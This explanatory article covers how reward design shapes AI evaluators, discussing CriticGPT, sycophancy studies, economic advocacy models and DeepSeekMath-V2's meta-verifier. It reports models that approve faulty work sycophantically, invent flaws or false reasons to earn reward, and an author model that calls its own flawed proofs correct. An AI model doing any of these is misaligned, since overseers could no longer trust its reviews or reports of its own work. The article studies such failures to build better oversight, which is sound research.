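# Adversarial and collaborative evaluators in AI systems: what happens when a critic is rewarded for finding flaws

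## How an evaluator's reward shapes what it reports

In AI, an evaluator is a model or person that assesses another's work. Developers use evaluators to review code, grade a model's answers during training, check the conclusions of AI agents and examine finished models. The model or person whose work is assessed is the author, and an evaluator that returns a list of claimed flaws is a critic. Whoever sets up the system decides, deliberately or not, what the critic is rewarded for. An adversarial evaluator is rewarded for finding a flaw or defeating the author, whatever happens to the work afterwards. A collaborative evaluator is rewarded when the final work is better, or is instructed to help the author. The same critic can report quite different flaws under the two arrangements.

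*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives the example of a short Python function that should return n separate empty lists. Its one line of code, `[[]] * n`, runs without an error, but it puts the same inner list in all n places, so a change to one list changes them all.

Suppose three reviewers read the program. The first, who is paid for every flaw reported, gives the shared list and adds that the function's name is not very descriptive and that the program will crash when n is zero. The complaint about the name is a nitpick, meaning that it is true but too small to matter. The complaint about the crash is a false alarm, because Python returns an empty list there. (When a model makes up a flaw like this, papers call it hallucinated.) The second reviewer, who is paid only if the program works in the end, reports the shared list, suggests a repair, ignores the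 name, and probably tries n = 0 before mentioning it. The third is paid if the author is pleased. An author who wants working code may be grateful to hear about the bug, but one who hoped to be finished will not be, so "looks good" is the safer reply.

Human evaluators usually work for money, which can also lead them to turn down the work, split one flaw into several reports, or consider how their findings will affect next year's contract. A model's incentive is more often a training reward, a score that the training algorithm uses to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The model keeps the learned behaviour after training ends and the rewards stop.

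The easiest incentive to set up is a role in a prompt, such as an instruction to look for every reason to reject the work. The model is neither rewarded nor penalized for how it plays the role, so the role works only as far as earlier training has taught the model to follow such instructions. A role can also be only partly adversarial. *Weakly-adversarial critic*, an entry in the anonymous engineering wiki sysdesign-wiki, describes a critic that audits its colleagues but shares their goal, which puts it between a helper and an outright opponent. Its example is a set of security agents at the software company Slack, though the entry acknowledges that Slack asserts this stance without measuring it.

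### When a report pays

Let a critic gain b for each flaw that somebody confirms and lose c for each flaw that somebody rejects, and let silence cost nothing. If the critic puts the chance of confirmation at p, a report is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average. That is zero or more when

p ≥ c/(b + c).

With no penalty (c = 0), the threshold is zero and the critic should report everything, including the imaginary crash. A penalty of a quarter of the reward (c = b/4) puts the threshold at 20%. When the penalty equals the reward (c = b), the critic should report whatever it thinks is more likely than not to be a flaw. The critic doesn't need to lie at any of these settings. Its honest opinion of every line of code can stay the same while the penalty changes how many flaws it reports.

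The formula also covers the reviewer who wants the program to work, if b stands for the value of a repair, which differs from flaw to flaw, and c for the time an author wastes on a false alarm. If a false alarm wastes 4 units and repairing a security hole is worth 100, the reviewer should report a possible hole at a confidence of about 4%. For a cosmetic fix worth 1 unit, the threshold is 80%. OpenAI has published a formula of this kind for the comments of its code reviewer, Codex. For a reviewer whose reward depends on the author's good mood, b can be negative even when the flaw is real, and then no confidence is high enough to justify reporting it.

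A validator, which can be a test, a second model or a person, decides whether a reported flaw is real. The critic should estimate the chance that the validator will confirm the flaw. This is not quite the same as the chance that the flaw is real, because all validators make mistakes.

### Rare flaws and lenient validators

Suppose a program has 100 suspicious spots, of which 10 are real flaws, and a critic flags 90% of the real flaws and 20% of the other spots. It reports 9 real flaws and 18 false alarms. Its recall, the share of real flaws that it reports, is 90%, but its precision, the share of its reports that are real, is only one third. In a worse program, where 50 of the 100 spots are real flaws, the same critic reports 45 real flaws and 10 false alarms. Its precision rises to 82% because flaws are more common, even though the critic has not improved.

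In the first program, each flag has a one-in-three chance of being right. If the penalty for a false flag equals the reward for a correct one (c = b), the critic loses 9b over its 27 reports, so it would do better to report nothing unless it can tell its good flags from its bad ones. If c = b/4, the same reports earn it 4.5b. A designer who sets the penalty without knowing how rare the flaws are can end up with a critic that reports nothing or one that raises many false alarms.

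When errors are rare, a validator can also look accurate while missing most of them. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models check feedback that models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by school students. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it. Most validators accepted more than 96% of valid comments but typically caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones. About 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a validator that approved everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time.

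If such a validator decides whether a critic is rewarded, it will confirm about three of every four worthless comments. Even when the penalty c equals the reward b, the critic gains half of b on average by submitting a comment it has already identified as wrong. The penalty would have to exceed three times the reward for submitting such comments to produce an average loss.

A stricter validator can also reject more valid comments. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid comments, the best rate in the study, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the worst. At those rates, if 75 of 1,000 comments were invalid, it would correctly reject about 40 comments and wrongly reject about 150. Jain and colleagues improved on majority vote by letting any four of the 14 validators veto a comment. The veto still accepted 95.5% of valid comments and raised the share of invalid ones caught from 19.2%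 to 30.9%, though most invalid comments still passed.

The same two error rates, for rejecting right answers and for accepting wrong ones, distort any score a model judge gives. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reports that judges generally overrate weak systems and underrate strong ones. A judge that accepts 96% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones would give a system with 50% accuracy a score of 85.5%.

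Evaluators can err towards leniency or harshness. In *OSReward* (2026), which covers judges of agents that operate a computer, wrongful acceptances outnumber wrongful rejections by three to one, or about two to one among the strongest judges. Newer models can be harsh when they review hardware code, however. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test by Mahmud that gave twelve current models matched pairs of correct and buggy modules. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, while the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. Half of the modules in the test were buggy. In ordinary work, where bugs are rarer, the same rejection rates would mean far lower precision.

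### Sycophancy and the habit of approval

One possible explanation for the lenient cases is sycophancy, which means agreeing with a view because someone holds it rather than because the evidence supports it. Submitting work implies that the submitter thinks it is right, so a sycophantic model might well be a lenient reviewer. The validation rates above can't show whether this happened, because a validator that detects an error but doesn't report it gets the same score as one that misses it.

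Still, it is clear how training could produce the habit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this increases agreement with false beliefs. In idealised RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

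Suppose a user states something false and the untrained model agrees 30% of the time. If agreement earns a reward of 1 and correction earns 0, with β = 1, the model agrees 54% of the time after training. If it had agreed only 1% of the time at first, training would raise that to just 2.7%. The reward therefore amplifies an existing tendency, and a model that almost never agreed before training still rarely does. Shapira and colleagues prove that under light optimisation, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones on prompts with a false belief. Under strong optimisation, the average is no longer a reliable predictor, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can dominate.

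People reward agreement to some extent. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded three large collections of human comparisons and measured how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where the user was right and agreement was proper. The result seems to depend a good deal on who does the rating. On plainly invalid moral claims, raters favoured agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website vote, but disfavoured it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

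In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) doubt that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after every step of training, using three benchmarks that test whether a model gives up a correct answer under pushback, echoes the user's opinions, or flatters people who ask for personal advice. Before any preference training, when the models had learned only from raw text and example answers, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

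This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, but Yang and colleagues point out one large gap. Bigger commercial models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so human approval could have had an indirect influence through those answers.

A model used as a critic probably starts with some inclination to agree, which a new instruction or a last round of training has to counteract. Context can strengthen that inclination. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. That is at least a reason to give a reviewing model only the information about the author that the review requires.

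### The case for opposed advocates

If evaluators lean towards approval, one remedy is to hire someone whose job is to object, as courts have long done. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) makes the economic argument for this, and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates its model compactly.

A judge chooses between option A, option B and the status quo. There may be evidence for A, for B, for both or for neither. Looking for evidence for one option costs an investigator K and succeeds with probability x. The judge picks A if only evidence for A turns up, picks B if only evidence for B turns up, and otherwise keeps the status quo. The judge can pay investigators only according to the decision, because contracts can't depend on the evidence itself.

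Suppose a single neutral investigator is paid w whenever the decision moves away from the status quo, and each search costs K and finds evidence with probability x. Searching one side earns xw − K on average. Searching both sides earns 2x(1 − x)w − 2K, because finding evidence on both sides leaves the status quo in place. The second search therefore adds x(1 − 2x)w − K. If x is one half or more, this is negative however large w is, so the investigator will never search both sides. If x is below one half, a large enough w makes the second search worthwhile. With x = 0.3 and K = 1, the judge has to promise about 8.3 and pays 3.5 on average for work that costs 2.

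The neutral investigator failed because a thorough search that turns up two conflicting facts is paid the same as no search. Two advocates solve this problem. Each searches on one side only and receives K/[x(1 − x)], about 4.8 in the example, if the decision favors that side. Each earns 1 on average, which just covers the cost of the search, so the judge gets both searches for an average of 2.

How far this applies to AI evaluators depends mostly on the assumption about payment. If the judge could pay K/x for each piece of evidence, one investigator would do just as well as two. A developer who can confirm every flaw with a test can reward an evaluator this way, and so doesn't need an opposing evaluator on these grounds. The case for two investigators is stronger when a judge sees only competing arguments and gives a verdict, as in experiments with debate between models.

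The model also assumes that nobody can forge or hide evidence. But an advocate who finds a fact that helps the other side has a strong incentive to hide it. A language model can also invent facts, with very little penalty unless the designer adds one.

Later work relaxes the assumptions one at a time, which sometimes weakens the case for opposing advocates. In a model by Beniers and colleagues, evidence arrives in two stages. Once A's advocate has found something, B can at best draw, so B's advocate stops looking unless the judge rewards draws as well as wins. But rewarding draws also rewards advocates who did nothing. Letting the advocates take turns avoids some of that waste, but makes the decision slower or the search less thorough.

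Unequal stakes are another difficulty. In *Searching for evidence*, Gössl, Kusterer and Wambach (2019) model a firm with much to gain against a regulator with little to gain. The regulator may give up searching. Allowing fewer questions to be investigated can get the regulator to search again and, on balance, improve the decision.

Whether opposed parties are better than a neutral inquiry depends most on whether the parties can lie. In Shin's 1998 model, where they cannot, a judge always does better with two opposed parties than with her own inquiry. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) lets the parties misreport at a cost and finds that there are always some conditions under which the neutral inquiry yields more information. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, find that adding an opposed source helps the decision-maker if misreporting costs that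 source enough. For opposition to help, then, c in the reporting threshold must be well above zero, and the validator must be good enough to impose it.

### What to measure

A single score is not enough to evaluate a critic. McAleese and colleagues describe two critiques of the same buggy program. One correctly explains a serious bug but also makes a false claim. The other has perfect precision because it contains no errors, but it is close to useless because it raises only two minor quibbles.

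So each case requires counting at least the real flaws the critic missed and the false alarms it raised. These counts don't measure what the author did with the report, so the quality of the final work has to be checked too. An author can ignore a correct warning about the shared list, or break working code while fixing a crash that never happens.

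## CriticGPT: a code critic trained on planted bugs

In June 2024 OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT had shaped the methods behind OpenAI's later deployed reviewer, though it wasn't itself suitable for use in practice. But McAleese and colleagues, who built CriticGPT, described its training in enough detail to trace the critic's incentive from the rating form to the finished critique.

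OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF, so its reward depended on contractors who compared its answers. When a contractor overlooks a bug, training can reward ChatGPT for writing it. OpenAI explained in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming subtler and harder for contractors to spot, and that CriticGPT was meant to point them out. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues had already trained critics to imitate human criticism of summaries, and people found about 50% more flaws with the critics' help. OpenAI trained CriticGPT with a reward as well as by imitation of human text.

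The critic reads a question and an answer, then returns a list of comments, each attached to a quote from the answer. In one example, the user wants a Python function that opens files only if they are in the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with that string, so it would also open files in a directory called `/safedir-old`. CriticGPT flagged this security hole. It also flagged that the function opens files only for reading, although the user never asked to write to them.

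### Training the critic

Before any critic was trained, a contractor inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractor then described the bug in writing, as if they had just caught it in a code review.

Contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries, because raters can't tell good critiques from bad ones using a bug that every critique catches. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably subtler. OpenAI replaced the critic twice during data collection, so some contractors were trying to fool ChatGPT and others were trying to fool an early CriticGPT.

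The same contractor next compared four critiques of the altered code: three from models, and the contractor's own description of the bug. A form asked for scores from 1 to 7 on whether each critique

- pointed out the planted bug;
- missed any other clear and severe problem;
- contained a nitpick;
- contained a fake problem;
- was concise;
- was good overall, relative to the others.

The rest was ordinary RLHF: a reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and CriticGPT trained against its scores.

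The critic was therefore rewarded for the critique as a whole, not for each flaw it found. The instructions told contractors to favor critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise, and that avoided nitpicks. An additional complaint raised the reward only if the reward model predicted that a contractor would like the whole critique better with it. This put the penalty c for a false alarm, in the reporting threshold c/(b + c), above zero, but nobody had chosen its size, which depended on how much false alarms annoyed the contractors.

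The reward also did not depend on whether anybody repaired the code, so CriticGPT was not a collaborative evaluator in the strict sense. It was rewarded for pleasing a person, which could easily have made it lenient, but that person had just put a bug in the code and knew that "looks good" was wrong.

### Why a known bug makes a better reward

Someone who rates a critique of ordinary code has to check every claim in it and notice what it left out. The rater may be unable to judge a claim about an obscure library, and may instead go by how confident or well written the critique is. If the rater already knows of one serious bug, they can at least easily check whether the critique caught it.

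McAleese and colleagues had several contractors rate the same critiques and measured how often the contractors agreed. They agreed much more often on whether a critique had caught the planted bug than on whether it contained a nitpick or was comprehensive. They also agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when the code had a planted bug. On ordinary ChatGPT code with low ratings, they often disagreed.

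If raters pick the better of two critiques 60% of the time, the better critique wins 60 of 100 comparisons and loses 40, a margin of 20. If knowing about the bug raises their accuracy to 80%, the margin grows to 60, and a reward model can learn the difference from far fewer examples.

A known bug also makes it possible to check whether a critic was right for the right reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects questions with solutions in which experts marked the errors. One of the paper's tests uses arguments that give the right verdict on a program but fail to identify what is wrong with it. A critic rewarded for the verdict alone would get full reward for such an argument, but a contractor who had planted the bug could see that the critique missed it.

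McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both natural and planted bugs. The researchers suspected that disagreement among the raters had produced a poorer reward model. That is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate this effect, because unmodified answers also contain fewer serious bugs to learn from. GPT-4 replaced the human raters in this test, too.

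A critic trained only on faulty programs may learn that every program is faulty. CriticGPT's training data included some unmodified answers. The token counts in the appendix imply roughly 7,300 answers with planted bugs and 5,700 without, although the text calls the planted kind the large majority. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which describes a later experiment with planted bugs, deliberately makes half of its training programs correct so that the model doesn't learn to call everything buggy.

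### The search rule

Reinforcement learning alone produced a critic whose critiques were much more precise than those of ordinary ChatGPT, but could be less comprehensive on natural bugs. OpenAI therefore added a search step that runs each time the critic is used.

The search forces the critic to begin a comment by quoting a passage from the answer. It generates four possible continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces another quotation from each. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques. The search then picks the one with the highest value of

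reward-model score + m × number of highlighted passages,

where m is the length modifier. The table shows how the choice changes with m for three invented critiques.

| Critique | Highlighted passages | Reward-model score | Total if m = 0 | Total if m = 0.3 | Total if m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.0 | **2.0** | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| B | 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | **2.5** | 3.1 |
| C | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | **3.5** |

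With no bonus for length, the search picks the single safe complaint. At m = 0.3 it picks B, and at m = 0.5 it picks C, the longest list. C has three more complaints than B and a reward-model score 1.1 lower, or about 0.37 per added complaint, so C beats B whenever m is above about 0.37, even if all three added complaints are false.

The search thus brings back a reward for each flaw the critic claims, confirmed or not, which the training had avoided. Only the reward model's score limits this effect. But the search also lets a developer make the critic more or less aggressive without retraining it. McAleese and colleagues used four settings of m, which gave averages of two, three, four and five highlighted passages. The standard version of CriticGPT used the setting that gave four.

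At higher settings, the critic found more of the real problems but also produced more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. Similarly, models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. A longer list is more likely to include any particular bug, along with nitpicks and hallucinations.

Better training can improve both sides of this trade-off. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT without search had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT that had been through a similar amount of training on ordinary data. Search with the critic's reward model made ordinary ChatGPT more comprehensive too, but never very precise.

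Nobody knew which setting was best for producing training data. To find out, OpenAI would have had to collect ratings and train an assistant for each setting, which was too expensive.

### Results on code and on "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues tested the critic on two kinds of bug. Contractors inserted the planted bugs, as in training. The natural bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes that a contractor had already caught during ordinary rating work. Raters compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

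The human critiques came from contractors in the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years of Python experience. They could run the code, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per critique.

The best-known result is that raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of cases on natural bugs. The paper's abstract gives this figure for a comparison with human critiques, while OpenAI's post gives it for a comparison with ChatGPT's. Both are correct, since an appendix table puts CriticGPT's win rate at 62.8% against people and 62.7% against ChatGPT. The intervals around these figures are 69% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals. A 95% interval for the comparison with people would run from roughly 58% to 67%, so the preference is real but moderate.

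On planted bugs, model critiques were preferred over human ones more than 80% of the time, and both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues thought this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, but also because they had gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and some bugs were difficult. The comparison therefore partly measures willingness to write a long review. The contractors also produced far fewer nitpicks and false alarms than either model.

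Special training still helped. The researchers roughly extrapolated that matching CriticGPT's rate of catching planted bugs with a bigger model alone would have taken about 30 times as much computing power in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from raw text.

CriticGPT was also useful outside code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

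The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, whereas the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general, so the two figures don't show that the critic made reviewers four times as good at finding errors. If the critic had flagged a quarter of the answers, reviewers would have confirmed problems in 6% of all answers, the same share as in an unaided second look. If it had flagged nearly all of them, the advantage would be close to fourfold. Reading the critique may also have led some reviewers to give a harsher rating. Even so, the result shows that contractors had approved many answers with serious problems, and that a critic could direct a second reviewer to some of them.

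### People working with the critic

In another experiment, the contractors started with a critique written by CriticGPT. They could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. They often kept or deleted comments, but less often edited them or added new ones. They mostly checked CriticGPT's comments and removed those that looked wrong.

Contractors using CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors alone, but no more comprehensive than those CriticGPT wrote alone. These teams invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone, though more than contractors alone. For a given level of comprehensiveness, the teams also made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT alone did at any setting of its search.

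Whether this makes the team better than the critic depends on how harmful false alarms are. Raters preferred the team's critiques to those of unassisted people 60.4% of the time, slightly below the 62.8% for CriticGPT alone. The difference is within the margin of error, so the human filter did not clearly improve overall preference.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, cite CriticGPT as a case in which adding a person did not improve on the AI's own performance. They looked for a better division of labor in a different task, checking 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini for factual errors. Their AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people. When people checked only the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when they were also shown the search results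 and quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict.

When the assistant also displayed its verdict and confidence, people relied on it too much. CriticGPT's comments are also verdicts, since they assert that a line is wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that its contractors sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated bug. Showing them an input on which the program fails might be safer, because they could run the program on it themselves. But this sort of help may not stay useful. Once the fact-checkers had more practice, even the evidence alone stopped improving their accuracy.

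### Planted bugs and natural ones

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the planted bugs in their tests were more severe than the natural ones and harder for people to catch. The natural bugs were easier partly because the researchers chose only ones that a contractor had already found. Neither set represents the natural bugs that everybody missed.

Before the search step, CriticGPT did relatively better on planted bugs than on natural ones. Its reward had trained it to find the kinds of bugs contractors thought to plant, so it learned to leave out many types of error that they rarely planted.

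One way to get more natural bugs is to let them happen by accident. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) told a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4 either to insert a bug deliberately or to add a new feature to existing software, and kept the new feature if it broke one of the software's tests. The accidental bugs involved changes to 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.3 for the deliberate ones, and their mix of types was closer to that of human mistakes. They were also harder to fix. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 41.4% of them, compared with 54.6% of the deliberate bugs. Sonwane and colleagues used these bugs to train models that repair code, so the benefit for critics is still a guess.

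McAleese and colleagues suggested training a model to plant the errors. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this on mathematical reasoning in *SPC*. One model turns a correct step in a solution into a wrong one, and a critic tries to detect the change. If the critic succeeds, it gains a point and the first model loses one. If it fails, the reverse happens. The model planting the errors is therefore rewarded for fooling the critic, whereas CriticGPT's bugs came from contractors whom OpenAI paid to make them hard to find.

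The planter could cheat by making a harmless change, which no critic should flag. Chen and colleagues therefore counted an altered step as wrong only if another model solved the problem at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. After two rounds of this training, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%.

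An opponent can also become too strong to learn from. Under CriticGPT's rule, the critic had to miss a bug in one of three tries. This excluded bugs that were too easy but set no upper limit on difficulty. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a reward that limits difficulty at both ends. An agent that plants bugs gets the highest reward when a second agent can repair them, but only rarely.

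The programs in the CriticGPT study were also short and didn't require looking through several files, and a comment could point to each bug in one place. Critics have improved since then, and *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tests them on proposed changes in whole software repositories. In its top five comments, the best agent, running Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the change was accepted and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. The bugs found afterwards are closer to the ones a critic most needs to catch, because human reviewers had already missed them.

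### The step that OpenAI did not test

CriticGPT was meant to help produce a better assistant. Contractors would catch more bugs, their ratings would improve, and a ChatGPT trained on those ratings would write better code. McAleese and colleagues tested the first step and assumed the rest, because training separate assistants with and without the critic's help was too expensive. They noted that the assumption might fail if the critic keeps making the same mistake, because contractors may copy it into their ratings, and a consistent bias could harm training more than scattered human errors.

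McAleese and colleagues ran several experiments on whether critiques make people's judgments more accurate, and the results were mostly negative. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques of both solutions did not help them significantly. The researchers suspected this was because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get passing solutions to such hard problems, while the critic had only one try at each solution. The critic was also an early version without the search step, so the finished CriticGPT might have done better.

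*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) offers later evidence that critiques can improve the model that learns from them. In its experiments, a weaker model criticized a stronger one, a filter removed the poor critiques, and the stronger model trained on the rest. The stronger model improved on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But the method used no human raters, so the results don't show whether people who work with a critic produce ratings that train a better assistant.

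## DeepSeekMath-V2 and RLAC: critics rewarded only for confirmed flaws

CriticGPT's reward depended on how much contractors liked a critique as a whole, so it could report an imaginary bug and still score fairly well. Two methods from November 2025 reward a critic for a reported flaw only when a separate check confirms it. In DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematical model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, a second model confirms the flaw. RLAC (reinforcement learning with adversarial critic), which trains models to write texts and programs, confirms it by consulting Wikipedia or running the program.

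### A proof checker that could invent its reasons

Developers usually train models to do mathematics by rewarding correct final answers. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and that many problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to check. Proof assistants such as Lean can check every step of a proof mechanically, but only if it is written in a formal language. DeepSeek wanted a model that could check proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, without a reference solution.

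The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap scored 0. The checker reads a problem and a proof, describes any flaws, and gives a score of its own. If the expert's score is s and the checker's is s′, the checker earned

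1 − |s′ − s|,

as long as it followed the required format.

Suppose a problem, much easier than those used in training, asks for every real number x with x² = 3x. The author divides both sides by x and concludes that 3 is the only solution. This loses the solution x = 0, so the expert scores the proof 0. A checker that reports the division and scores the proof 0 earns a reward of 1. A checker that scores it 0 but falsely claims the author squared both sides earns the same reward. The reward depends only on the score, so a checker that suspects a proof is wrong can invent the reason.

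This loophole doesn't exist on correct proofs. There the checker earns full reward only by giving a score of 1, which means it found no flaws. If it invented a flaw and lowered its score to match, it would lose at least half the reward.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu et al., 2026) measured how often models reject a proof for bad reasons. Experts annotated 888 proofs written by models, and eleven models then judged whether each proof was valid and explained why. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. That fell to 55.1% when its reasons also had to match the experts' analysis, so about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete reasons. The average drop across the eleven models was 12.3 percentage points. On valid proofs, the same requirement changed the results of ten of the eleven models by at most 0.2 points, which is consistent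 with the problem being confined to invalid proofs.

### Checking the checker

To close the loophole, DeepSeek had experts grade a set of the checker's analyses and trained another model, the meta-verifier, to give the same grades. The meta-verifier doesn't have to decide whether the proof is right. It compares the analysis with the proof, to see whether the author really did what the checker describes and whether that was a mistake. The grade m is 0 if none of the reported flaws is valid and 0.5 if only some are. It is 1 if all of them are valid, the analysis is accurately worded, and the score fits the flaws. The checker's new reward is

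(1 − |s′ − s|) × m.

For the faulty solution of x² = 3x, the two rewards work out as follows.

| Flaw reported by the checker | Checker's score | Old reward | Meta-verifier's grade | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing by x loses the solution 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squaring both sides adds false solutions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of these | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The grade in the last row is 1, even though the checker missed an obvious error, because the meta-verifier's instructions are to accept any analysis that reports no flaws, however wrong the proof is. The meta-verifier checks only for false alarms. The other factor in the reward penalizes missed flaws, and it is zero here because the expert scored the proof 0.

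This gives the checker little reason to list every flaw. Once one real flaw has justified the score, another complaint can't raise the reward, and it halves the reward if the meta-verifier rejects it. In the reporting threshold c/(b + c), b is zero for the extra complaint, so the checker should add it only if it is certain of the flaw. An author who wants a complete list of repairs would need a different reward. If a proof has one suspicious step and is otherwise correct, the threshold is 50%, because the checker earns 1 if it reports a fatal error or approves a correct proof, and 0 if it chooses wrongly.

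With the new reward, the meta-verifier's average grade for the checker's analyses on a validation set rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the checker's scores for the proofs stayed equally accurate. But DeepSeek had trained the checker to get high grades from this same meta-verifier, so some of the rise could come from the checker learning what the meta-verifier tends to grade highly, not from better analyses. Shao and colleagues don't report grades from human experts before and after the change.

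The average also includes analyses that report no flaws and so can't lose marks for inventing any. If these analyses made up half of the validation set and all received a grade of 1, the average for the other half would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92.

The experiments by Kong and colleagues offer more independent evidence. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to check proofs, once with a reward for the verdict alone and once with a reward for both the verdict and the reasons. On 94 proofs it had not trained on, the model rejected 67.3% of the invalid ones with the first reward and 72.1% with the second. The test counted only verdicts, so rewarding good reasons also seems to have helped the model find errors. But the test set was so small that the difference amounts to a handful of proofs at most.

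Their meta-verifier is also given the experts' own analysis, so unlike DeepSeek's, it can lower the grade of a checker that missed an error. Human assessors agreed with its grades 96.7% of the time.

Training made the checker harsher with or without the reward for reasons. Its acceptance of valid proofs fell from 76.1% to about 66%. More expert annotations, mostly of faulty proofs, lowered it further, to 56.8%. Kong and colleagues then had models repair some of the faulty proofs and added the repaired versions to the training data. Acceptance of valid proofs rose to 81.4%, and the checker still rejected 77.0% of invalid ones. The balance between correct and faulty work in the training data apparently affected these false alarms more than the reward did.

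A confirmation step can also help without any training. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a test on 21 proofs in which three ordinary checking systems approved invalid proofs and reported nonexistent gaps in valid ones. An agent that had to confirm each flaw before rejecting a proof caught all ten invalid proofs and approved eight of the eleven valid ones. It stopped at ambiguous, unstated conventions in the other three. These results are encouraging, but the test was very small.

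### An author rewarded for admitting mistakes

DeepSeek used the checker to train an author. At first, when the researchers asked the author to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws. They therefore made the author's assessment of its own work part of its reward:

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (honesty of the self-assessment).

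The honesty part of the reward uses the same formula as the checker's reward. The author has to predict the score the checker will give the proof, and any flaws it reports have to be real.

A correct proof that the author calls correct earns 1. A fatally flawed proof earns nothing if the author calls it correct, but 0.24 if the author gives it a 0 and identifies the real flaw. A proof with a minor gap, scored 0.5, earns 0.62 if the author admits the gap and 0.50 if the author claims the proof is perfect. The prompt also includes this warning to the author: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

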